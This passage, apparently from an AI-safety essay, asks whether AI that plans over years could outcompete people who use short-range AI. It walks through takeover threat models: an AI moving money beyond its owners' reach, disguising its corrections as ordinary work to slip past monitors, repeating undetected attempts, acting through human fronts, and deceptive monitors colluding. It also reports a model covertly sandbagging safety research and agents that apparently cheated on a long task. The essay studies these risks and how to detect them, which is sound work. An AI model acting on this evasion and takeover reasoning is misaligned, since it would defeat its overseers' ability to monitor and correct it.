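Bismarck's case shows that improvisation can serve an aim for years, but not how often it works. People remember him because he succeeded, and many politicians who improvised towards equally ambitious aims have been forgotten. His accounts of what he had wanted also changed with his political purposes, so it is hard to tell how much of his success came from foresight and how much from making good use of luck.

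### Irreversible steps and late results

Feedback can't correct a mistake that ends the plan. If the bicycle-light firm has a 2% chance of going bankrupt each quarter, it has only a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of lasting ten years. The firm has to recognise dangerous decisions in advance or keep enough cash to survive them.

An AI system that tried to take control from its owners might get only one attempt. If it tried to move money out of their reach and failed, for example, they could switch it off. It would need to predict accurately whether the attempt would succeed. But that forecast might have to cover only a few hours or days, and the system could wait for years until the odds looked good. Irreversible steps require long-range forecasts mainly when their results take a long time to appear, as with a factory that takes eight years to pay for itself.

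*The role of communication delays in the optimal control* (2025) proves that when a stable system changes much faster than measurements arrive, the measurements are useless for controlling it. If half of any gap in the firm's sales disappears each week, a report that arrives ten weeks late describes a gap that has since shrunk by 99.9%. Ignoring the report does little harm because sales recover on their own. In an unstable system, the gap would have kept growing.

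Hidden results are harder to handle because the plan may appear to be succeeding. The bicycle-light system could adjust prices every month to keep sales on target while its aggressive bargaining slowly lost the trust of the big bicycle makers. If the makers revealed this only when their contracts ended in year eight, 95 monthly corrections would not have prevented it. The system would have needed to predict the loss of trust or think to ask the makers about it.

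### Secret plans and opponents who react

A planner that has to hide what it is doing can't correct its course freely, because each correction may expose the plan. Suppose each correction has an independent 1% chance of doing so. Correcting at every step for 100 steps gives a 63% chance of exposure. Correcting only every tenth step lowers this to under 10%, but gives errors longer to build up. If σ is the typical error from a single step, the typical error before each correction is 3.2σ when errors simply add up and 591σ when they double each step. Secrecy therefore makes it far harder to stay on course in an unstable setting than in a stable one.

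Some plans need little secrecy. Bismarck described his intentions to foreign diplomats and still carried them out. An AI system might also disguise its corrections as ordinary work, and watching for unusual actions would then reveal little.

Opponents cause a different problem, because they observe and replan too. Suppose the bicycle-light firm always responds by setting its price 5% below its rival's, and the rival does the same. After ten cuts each, the price has fallen to 36% of its starting level. Both firms corrected their prices promptly, and neither gained a lasting advantage. To avoid this, the firm would have to predict its rival's reaction before making the first cut.

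Yu and colleagues proved that model predictive control does nearly as well as possible even when an adversary picks the shocks that hurt its performance most. But their adversary can pick shocks only from a limited range, and the controller knows the next several exactly. A real opponent can hide its next move, gather allies or change the rules.

The outcome also depends on which side can adjust faster and which can act more forcefully. An AI system that adjusts its plan every minute has a large advantage over owners who review its work once a month. But if the owners can cut off its access in a single step, the system has to predict what would make them do so, because it might be unable to correct anything afterwards.

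## Would a long-range planner outcompete people who use short-range AI?

A long-range planner would probably have less of an advantage over people who use short-range AI than over people working alone. How much less depends mainly on whether AI can explain the best long-term strategies to the people who have to approve them, and on whether people can trust their own AI systems.

### More powerful than whom?

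Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build AI that can plan over years. They argue that people would lose control only if a further hypothesis were true: "In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful." If it were, a company or country that limited itself to short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage.

The argument is that a dangerous planner would face people who already had excellent AI for writing software, finding security flaws and doing research. Suppose that on a scale of ability the planner scores 100, people alone score 10, and people with short-term AI score 90. The planner's tenfold advantage over people alone is a poor guide to who would win, because it would be competing with people who score 90.

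Barak and Edelman expect the second gap to be small because they think AI will help most with work that people can evaluate soon after it is done. In their view, an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

### Two bicycle-light firms

In the thought experiment, two firms compete to sell, say, bicycle lights. AI runs every part of one firm, including its strategy. The other has a human chief executive, with AI engineers and advisers as good as its rival's. Both firms can design a light or forecast next month's sales equally well, so any advantage in foresight has to come from whoever sets the strategy.

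The human chief executive will act only on advice people can follow and check, while the AI chief executive might choose a strategy nobody can summarise. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and to every one after that. With five plausible replies at each of six turns, a full explanation would cover 15,625 lines of play.

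They doubt that such strategies are worth much outside games, because real markets are too unpredictable for long chains of moves and countermoves. They also find no evidence in the successes of deep learning that an AI would have superhuman business intuition. They add that great executives' gut feelings are often about which measure matters most, such as market share rather than short-term profit, and an adviser could recommend that in one sentence.

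The answer depends on how much better the best inexplicable strategy is than the best explicable one. AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligent one, because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable. Even a small gap can matter over a long period. If an AI-run firm grew 1% faster than its rival each quarter, it would gain 49% on that rival in ten years.

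A 49% lead falls short of the total domination the hypothesis describes, but it might be enough to persuade other firms to appoint AI chief executives. People could then give up control of much of the economy without ever being outcompeted. Barak and Edelman reply that sensible boards would not trust an AI blindly, since they already struggle to evaluate human chief executives. That difficulty could also protect a bad AI chief executive, because a board that can't tell good strategy from luck may keep an AI that has had a few good years.

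### What the Swedish army tests measured

The Swedish scores that Barak and Edelman cite come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), a study of whether Swedish democracy attracts able leaders. The study uses tests that the army gave to nearly all Swedish men at 18 or 19. A written test measured problem solving and other mental skills on a scale from 1 to 9, where each point is half a standard deviation. Psychologists also interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score on the same scale.

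| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Barak and Edelman use only the cognitive scores, and they argue that leaders do not come from the top 0.1%. The test can't identify that group, because everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average gets a 9. But a profession drawn entirely from the top 0.1% would average 9, and heads of large firms average 6.7, so most of them must fall below the top 0.1%.

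Intelligence may still matter a lot for long-range decisions. Among chief executives, the cognitive score rises with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.7. Large firms may attract more qualified applicants, but if intelligence stopped helping as decisions became more complex, we would expect the opposite pattern. The heads of large firms score higher than the doctors on leadership, a measure that also covers perseverance and the ability to carry out plans.

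More fundamentally, the average intelligence of people who get a job doesn't measure how much intelligence helps them do it. Suppose firms promoted the top 0.1% of people on the sum of intelligence and 15 other traits, all independent and equally useful. Those promoted would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 3.37/√16 = 0.84 on intelligence. That is close to the Swedish figure of 0.85, even though more intelligence always helps in this example.

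*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) used the same army tests for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies. It defined large companies by assets rather than staff. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. Non-cognitive ability was the best predictor of who became a chief executive.

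Some of their results favour Barak and Edelman, because they suggest that companies have no shortage of people with raw ability at 18. For every head of a large company, more than a hundred male managers had a better combination of traits than the median head but never ran a large company during the seven years studied. The three traits also explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive.

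Barak and Edelman add that if greater intelligence made chief executives much better at their jobs, companies would already be hiring smarter ones, given how well they pay. This is a reasonable argument about the people available to hire, but we can't infer from it how a mind far outside the human range would do, because no company has ever been able to hire one.

Vanessa Kosoy made a related objection in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay. She argued that test scores stop being informative at the top, where people excel at different things, and that business acumen and military genius do exist. Barak replied that great leaders also have to suit their situation. His examples were Steve Jobs, who made Apple a huge success but failed at NeXT, and Abraham Lincoln, who might not have handled the Cold War as well as the Civil War. Kosoy answered that brilliant mathematicians fail at some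 problems too, and that a large enough gap in talent can still produce very lopsided results.

Kosoy is right that occasional failures don't disprove talent. Adams and colleagues also cite research showing that individual chief executives measurably affect their firms' performance. But nobody knows how much of that effect comes from foresight, rather than from managing people well or working hard.

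### Can people check a plan they could not have found?

Barak and Edelman also claim that people may be able to get most of the benefits of a long-term planner without its goals. One way would be to extract useful parts of it for short-term tasks, as researchers already do with trained networks. Barak and Edelman give the example of Stockfish, a chess program that incorporated ideas from AlphaZero and later beat programs trained the way AlphaZero was, though Stockfish itself was not trained by reinforcement learning.

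The example is not very convincing, because winning a chess game is a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's own definition. Stockfish's developers borrowed knowledge about chess, but they did not have to separate it from a long-term goal. One commenter thought it would be extremely difficult to separate the two in a system that had a long-term goal. Barak agreed that this was an open question, but thought it might not arise if developers trained powerful systems on short-term goals from the start.

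Another way would be to have the planner explain itself. Computer scientists have found that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Barak and Edelman give the example of quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover but undergraduates now learn.

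However, undergraduates can rely on a century of experiments, whereas a new ten-year strategy has no track record, so the plans in dispute are the hardest to check. The bicycle-light firm could still check parts of a strategy. For example, it could check whether its cash would last if sales were 20% below forecast, and which results in year two would mean the plan was failing.

The training method MONA makes a similar compromise by relying on an overseer's approval of each step. The human-led firm would lose little by using a system trained this way if most good strategies can be explained, but a lot if many resemble AlphaGo's Move 37.

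It can also be hard to classify an AI as short-term or long-term. In a reply listed in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Edelman considered an agent rewarded for the predicted long-term consequences of its actions rather than the actual ones. He called this an interesting middle ground, but thought it was closer to a long-term agent. If the agent could predict well enough to see that taking power from people would be useful, it would presumably include that in its plans. An adviser that only scored ten-year strategies could raise the same problem if people adopted whatever scored highest.

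### Telling short-term AI what to do

Short-term AI helps people only if they can specify its tasks. Kosoy imagined people using it to defend against a long-term AI in a cyberwar. Each step of the defence might be a short-term task, but someone would have to define "prevent hacking" precisely enough for an AI to do it.

Barak answered that hacking is fairly well specified, because experts catalogue and score vulnerabilities and can test an attack by running it. Kosoy accepted that hacking was an especially bad example, but argued that the problem remained even there. Writing a complete specification for realistic software would take enormous effort, and a proof that the software is safe would not cover a flaw in the hardware. Defences against biological attacks would be even harder to verify.

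Barak replied that defenders don't need proofs, because attackers and defenders already race to find unknown flaws and AI would help both. This argument works well for the balance of power in cybersecurity, but it doesn't help much with goals that are hard to define. The bicycle-light firm can easily ask for a light that weighs under 60 grams, but it has no quick way to test whether it is keeping its suppliers' trust.

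Developers have made some progress since that exchange. Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models also follow their specifications better. But he adds that dishonesty and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what people wanted) remain unsolved, and that models are still far less reliable than high-stakes uses require.

### Advantages that need no foresight

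An AI chief executive could outcompete a human one without seeing further ahead. Suppose a major decision takes ten days of analysis and one day of the chief executive's time. If AI does the analysis 100 times as fast, the human-led firm needs 1.1 days per decision, and most of that is the chief executive's day. If AI also makes the decision 100 times as fast, the AI-run firm needs 0.11 days, so it can decide ten times as often.

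Faster decisions matter a great deal during a cyberattack, but hardly at all if the next decision depends on a bicycle maker that takes three months to reply. The human-led firm could also let its AI make urgent decisions within set limits, although each exception would reduce its chief executive's control.

Copying has a similar effect. Both firms can make as many copies of their AI engineers as they can afford, but only the firm run by an AI can also copy its chief executive. Those copies could negotiate with 200 bicycle shops and pool what they learned in one morning. But they would have the same weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one might fool them all.

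Kosoy expects AI systems to coordinate better than people, who exchange information slowly and have limited trust in one another. AI systems might even be able to prove to each other that they are trustworthy. Barak replied that the right comparison is between whole systems, and that people would give short-term AI the tasks that need speed or a large memory. Kosoy doubted that a person with easily specified short-term AI would be equivalent to a faster, larger version of that person.

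Barak's answer works for tasks that people can delegate, but it doesn't account for the time they need to understand and approve a decision. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he himself contrasts the speed at which AI systems communicate and decide with the slow pace of human institutions, and concludes that existing institutions can't be relied on to make AI safe by default.

Persuasion might be another advantage. Barak and Edelman are sceptical, noting that superior intelligence is of limited use in getting a dog to give up a bone. One reader pointed out that people are still better at this than other dogs, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more.

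Human leaders have an advantage because people are more willing to trust them than an AI. Barak expects most people to keep AI out of leading positions unless it is better by a huge margin. Kosoy answered that it might be that much better, and that if it weren't, it could work through a human front, since plenty of people would volunteer for the money and status. The human-led firm would then be competing with an AI-led firm that looked just like it.

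### Contests between people and machines

Nobody seems to have run Barak and Edelman's contest between two real firms for long enough to learn which would win. Chess is the closest comparison. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs alone. Barak and Edelman found no major tournament of that kind since AlphaZero's release, presumably because the person would no longer add anything.

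Chess shows that a person working with software can stop being useful as the software improves. But chess has fixed rules and a fixed goal, whereas the head of a firm also has to decide what counts as success. A person might remain useful for that even after AI became better at every other part of the job.

Recent tests address only parts of this question. Metaculus's contests between bots and professional forecasters scored predictions, not decisions based on them. In Andon Labs' simulated vending market, the AI systems competed only against each other.

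A business game between AI alone and people with AI advisers could test the hypothesis more directly. Both teams would need the same computing budget, and the game would have to last long enough for early investments to pay off. Giving both teams the same number of decisions would remove the advantage of speed. If AI alone still won easily, and the advisers could not explain its best moves to their human partners, that would be good evidence for the kind of strategies Barak and Edelman doubt.

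### Can people rely on their own AI?

The comparison between the two firms assumes that the human-led firm's AI is on its side. One commenter objected that if many AI systems had goals that people oppose, those defending people might join the attackers instead. Edelman replied that this would make the hypothesis true only if AI systems were extremely consistent in their deception. If only some were deceptive, the others could still help people.

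This is less reassuring if the systems are similar. Suppose the bicycle-light firm uses ten AI monitors, each with a 30% chance of being deceptive. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are deceptive is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If the ten are copies of one model, the probability is 30%. The commenter also noted that people may be unable to tell which systems are deceptive, and that selecting the best-performing systems could favour the deceptive ones.

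Barak has since put more emphasis on monitoring. One of his six points from 2025 is that "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence." He introduces it with the example of Kim Jong Un, whom he considers one of the most misaligned people who ever lived and who has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. The comparison has limits because a superintelligence, unlike Kim, could copy itself and work in offices in every other country.

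Barak argues in the same essay that detection is more important than prevention. This bears on a reader's objection to the 2022 essay that an AI has to find only one strategy that beats people, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. If people can detect attempts and respond in time, an AI that keeps trying has to avoid detection every time. Barak therefore wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety, including monitoring, which he thinks may need more computation than the work it checks. In the discussion of *Six thoughts on AI safety*, he added that some detection would always be necessary if most AI systems were aligned and a few were not.

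By March 2026, Barak thought that AI had passed the point where human supervision could be both reliable and scalable. Models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, however, so developers could still use them to monitor other models and improve alignment. He called this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far. But he warned that if models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already understand their own situation quite well.

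## Does weak forecasting make long-range planning less of a threat?

Weak forecasting is some reason, but not a strong one, to think that an AI system would carry out long-range plans badly. The best AI systems have caught up with trained people on short-range questions, so anyone reassured by their earlier, lower scores now has reason to be more concerned. If nobody can forecast the world, people defending themselves against an AI system's plans are handicapped as well as the system.

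### The reassuring argument

A harmful plan lasting years would have to survive many surprises, including the reactions of people who wanted to stop it. An AI system that predicted those reactions no better than a trained person would keep making mistakes, and people with their own AI tools would have many chances to notice them. So if AI systems forecast no better than trained people, or if nobody can do much better, most such plans would fail and the threat would be small.

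Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the claim about forecasting most clearly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that machines far outperform people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, which matters in few real-world tasks. They think the remaining error in many other tasks is mostly "irreducible", or due to chance. They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that the prediction is imprecise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration.

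According to the Carnegie Endowment, their scepticism goes back to Kapoor's doctoral research on how poorly AI predicts social outcomes, during which they found major flaws in studies of civil war prediction. Prospect reports that they also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events, such as revolutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI systems will be far easier to control if they are not much more capable than people using AI. They also expect that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue a single objective over a long horizon will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings.

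These claims make up most of the reassuring argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not say that poor forecasting makes AI safe. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both sides agree there that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give no system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. Narayanan still defended the "normal technology" view in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), but only "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that improve themselves.

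### Bad forecasters or an unpredictable world?

Whether current AI systems forecast badly depends on which systems are tested and when. Tournament scores test this claim directly, and they no longer support it for short questions. The best bots clearly trailed professional forecasters in mid-2025 but had drawn level by summer 2026. *AI and Its Consequences*, a set of predictions, gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. The prediction would have counted as correct if, for example, AI had beaten superforecasters who worked without AI, and the bots' tie with professionals falls just short of that.

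Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not pull far ahead of people at forecasting. Their view that nobody can forecast much better than people do is consistent with a tie, so only a clear lead would prove them wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) classes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be false, which is premature for forecasting. Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, treats the forecasting prediction as a test case. If AI scores level off near those of the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, but if the scores keep rising, AI may pass the human level in those areas too.

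Social prediction will probably stay hard, for several reasons that Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, gives in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026). The necessary data may not exist, as with much of what happens in North Korea. A system that learns from history tends to predict that history will repeat itself. People and governments also react to one another, whereas the weather doesn't change because someone prepares for it, and rival AI systems will be trying to predict each other's moves. Brenner doubts that more capable AI would solve this, because it would have its own biases, and "a machine with a point of view can be surprised". Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock add in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that it is often unclear which past events to compare a new one with.

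These are reasons to believe that forecasting has a limit, but they don't establish where it is. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that some error is irreducible but finds no reason to put the limit at the human level. Someone looking for the best possible forecasters in 1980 would have picked professional pundits. In 2010 they would have picked individual superforecasters, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

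Human performance can also stall well short of what is possible. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where people had reached about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Elections may be different, but people's failure to improve would look much the same whether or not better forecasts were possible.

Even if forecasting has a firm limit, AI could still surpass people at hacking, engineering or running thousands of projects at once. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* similarly argues that Alexander gives the "normal technology" view too much credit in the case where forecasting has irreducible error.

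### Unpredictability affects both sides

A planner with opponents may only need to forecast as well as they do, even if none of them forecasts accurately. Other factors will then decide the contest.

Suppose the bicycle-light firm and its rival repeatedly bet $1 million on a fair coin toss until one of them has no money left. Neither can predict the tosses. If the firm starts with $9 million and the rival with $1 million, the firm has a 90% chance of ending up with everything. In an unpredictable contest, the side with more resources usually wins. For now this favours people, who control far more money and infrastructure than AI systems do, but it would stop favouring them if they handed most of it over to AI systems.

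Brenner's historical cases are all failures by the side trying to foresee an attack. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. In 1962, the United States flew no spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. CIA analysts wrongly concluded that there were no offensive missiles there, reasoning that the Soviet Union had never done anything like placing them in Cuba. In 1973, Israel's military intelligence chief was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal. The attackers had an advantage that tournament forecasters lack, because they knew their own plans.

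But the same cases also partly support the sceptics. Japan lost the war it had started, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Surprising an opponent once takes far less foresight than predicting how that opponent will respond over the next four years.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that unpredictability makes AI a more serious challenge for institutions, which cannot rely on "the false comfort of prediction". They recommend resilience instead, meaning the ability to adapt to harms that nobody foresaw.

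The AI Futures Project uses COVID-19 to make a similar point, that doubt about how a danger will develop isn't evidence that the danger is small. In early March 2020, some people had reasonable doubts about the models, but they thought a very bad outcome unlikely partly because the world is hard to model and most of it changes slowly.

### Harm without long-range foresight

Some harms don't require long-term planning. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device, misbehaves and causes a catastrophic loss of data. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A system that does have a distant goal can often adjust its plan as it goes instead of predicting every step, as long as it sees results quickly and can survive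 its mistakes.

A planner may also get more than one try. Suppose an attempt to gain control of an important system has only a 5% chance of success. If failures go unnoticed and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. If people shut the planner down after its first failure, the chance stays at 5%. In this example, detecting failures makes a far bigger difference than a moderate improvement in forecasting would.

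Poor forecasting might make some systems more likely to attempt a harmful plan. A system that wrongly put its chance of success at 60% might act at once, while a better forecaster would see that the real figure was 5% and wait. The failed attempt could do damage, but it would also make people aware of the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to get warnings like this. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If someone asks a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. This is a good defence against clumsy systems but a weaker one against a system that behaves well until it has power. Safety then depends on detecting deception, whatever the system's forecasting scores. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering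 problem and think AI can help to detect it.

Persuasion could replace some forecasting too, because a system that can change people's minds has less need to predict them. Sceptics disagree about how likely this is. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will have no great advantage in persuasion, and note that the people being persuaded in existing tests have little at stake. In one study, the most they could lose was something like a £20 bonus, which would go to charity. Brenner thinks that AI can already change people's political views and that humanlike AI will be "wonderfully persuasive", though he doubts that it will predict events well.

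### How much should a forecasting score count?

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI systems could carry out a plan over several years against opposition. Half of those 200 would get weak scores in forecasting contests, compared with 80% of the other 800.

| | Weak scores | Strong scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could carry out the plan | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Could not | 640 | 160 | 800 |
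| Share that could | 14% | 38% | 20% |

A system has a 20% chance of being a capable planner before anyone sees its forecasting scores. Weak scores lower that chance to about 14%, because 100 of the 740 weak scorers are capable planners. Strong scores raise it to about 38%.

The assumptions that make weak scores reassuring also make strong scores worrying, because the estimates after each result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average to the original 20%. Someone who was reassured by the bots' poor results in 2025 should be worried by their parity with professionals in 2026.

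How much the scores change the estimate depends on how closely planning and forecasting skill go together. A sceptic might say that a capable long-range planner would almost never forecast badly, so that only 5% of capable systems would get weak scores. Weak scores would then lower the chance that a system is capable from 20% to 1.5%, which is very reassuring, but strong scores would raise it to 54%. If 75% of capable systems would get weak scores, the chance would be 19% after weak scores and 24% after strong ones, so the contests would hardly change the estimate.

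If chance keeps anyone from forecasting much better, weak scores are also less reassuring, because capable planners would score about the same as everyone else in a forecasting contest.

A low score may also reflect low effort. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Suppose 30% of the capable planners that could score strongly held back in the same way. Then 130 of the 200 capable planners would score weakly, and a weak score would lower the chance that a system is a capable planner only to 17%.

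### Parity on short questions can mislead too

The bots' recent results don't show that they can plan for years, either. The rise to 38% assumes that only 20% of systems that can't carry out a long plan would score well. The real share may be much higher, because a system can do well in today's contests by quickly finding data and news. If it were 45%, strong scores would raise the chance that a system can carry out a long plan only from 20% to 22%.

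Many forecasters in the survey Good Judgment discusses thought AI excelled at data-rich questions about weather, sport or finance, but struggled with geopolitical judgement, where data are sparse. Alexander accepts AI forecasts of next year's elections and wars, but is less sure about long-term, society-wide or strange questions, such as how mass immigration will affect Western society over many decades. He is confident that AI would beat the average person, but not that it would beat the smart people a reader personally trusts.

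Skill at predicting one thing may not carry over to another. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a member of the AI 2027 team, wrote an essay about what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded this. This is only one forecaster, but a long-range plan against human interests would depend mainly on predictions about social effects.

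The outcomes in forecasting contests also rarely depend on what the forecaster does. A system might forecast elections well but misjudge how its owners would react if it asked for access to the company's bank account. Another system might be mediocre at forecasting elections but predict its owners very well because it has worked with them every day for two years.

### What better tests would measure

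A more informative test would score an agent's forecasts of what its own actions will cause. The agent would forecast the result of each option before acting. A computer would then repeatedly choose between the options at random, so that testers could compare the results.

Suppose the bicycle-light firm can offer each of 2,000 past customers either a discount or a free mounting bracket. The agent forecasts that 40% of those offered the discount and 25% of those offered the bracket will buy again within three months. The firm makes each offer to half of the customers, chosen at random, and 32% of the discount group and 28% of the bracket group buy again. The agent's average forecast of 32.5% is close to the actual 30%. But it expected the discount to bring in 15 more buyers per hundred customers than the bracket, and the actual difference is only 4.

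This mistake would barely change an ordinary score. The agent's Brier score is 0.213, and it would have been 0.210 if the agent had given every customer a 30% chance. Testers should therefore score the predicted difference directly, since the firm needs that difference to decide which offer to make.

Random choice suits small, frequent decisions but not large ones, such as whether to build a factory. For those, testers could replay a game, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with *Freeciv*.

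Testers should also vary the horizon by asking the agent what the same action will lead to in one month, one year and three years, then measuring how fast its accuracy falls. The first answers could be scored after a month, but the last would take three years. Good Judgment has proposed a contest with some of these features. Forecasters would update their answers, the questions would come from real decision makers and cover different time horizons, and a public dashboard would show the results.

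Another useful test would compare an agent that can plan as far ahead as it likes with a version of itself that can consider only the coming week. Both would run the same business against human opponents who react to them. If they did equally well, the agent's success would probably come from speed or persistence. If the far-sighted version won, and the plans it had written in advance matched what happened, that would be much better evidence of long-range planning than a good tournament score. Testers could also check for low effort by presenting the same tasks sometimes as a safety test and sometimes as ordinary work.

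Long tests in realistic settings need careful records. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), by Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues, examines one such demonstration. Google had announced that a team of agents built an operating system from a single prompt. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and the agents appeared to have cheated in an earlier run. Google did not release the prompt, the code or the logs, or explain exactly what it counted as human help.

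Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues still value "open-world evaluations", their term for tests on long real-world tasks. They think this one adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The records of a long-range planning test should include every restart, human correction and practice run. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the foresight came from the agents or from the people who set them up.
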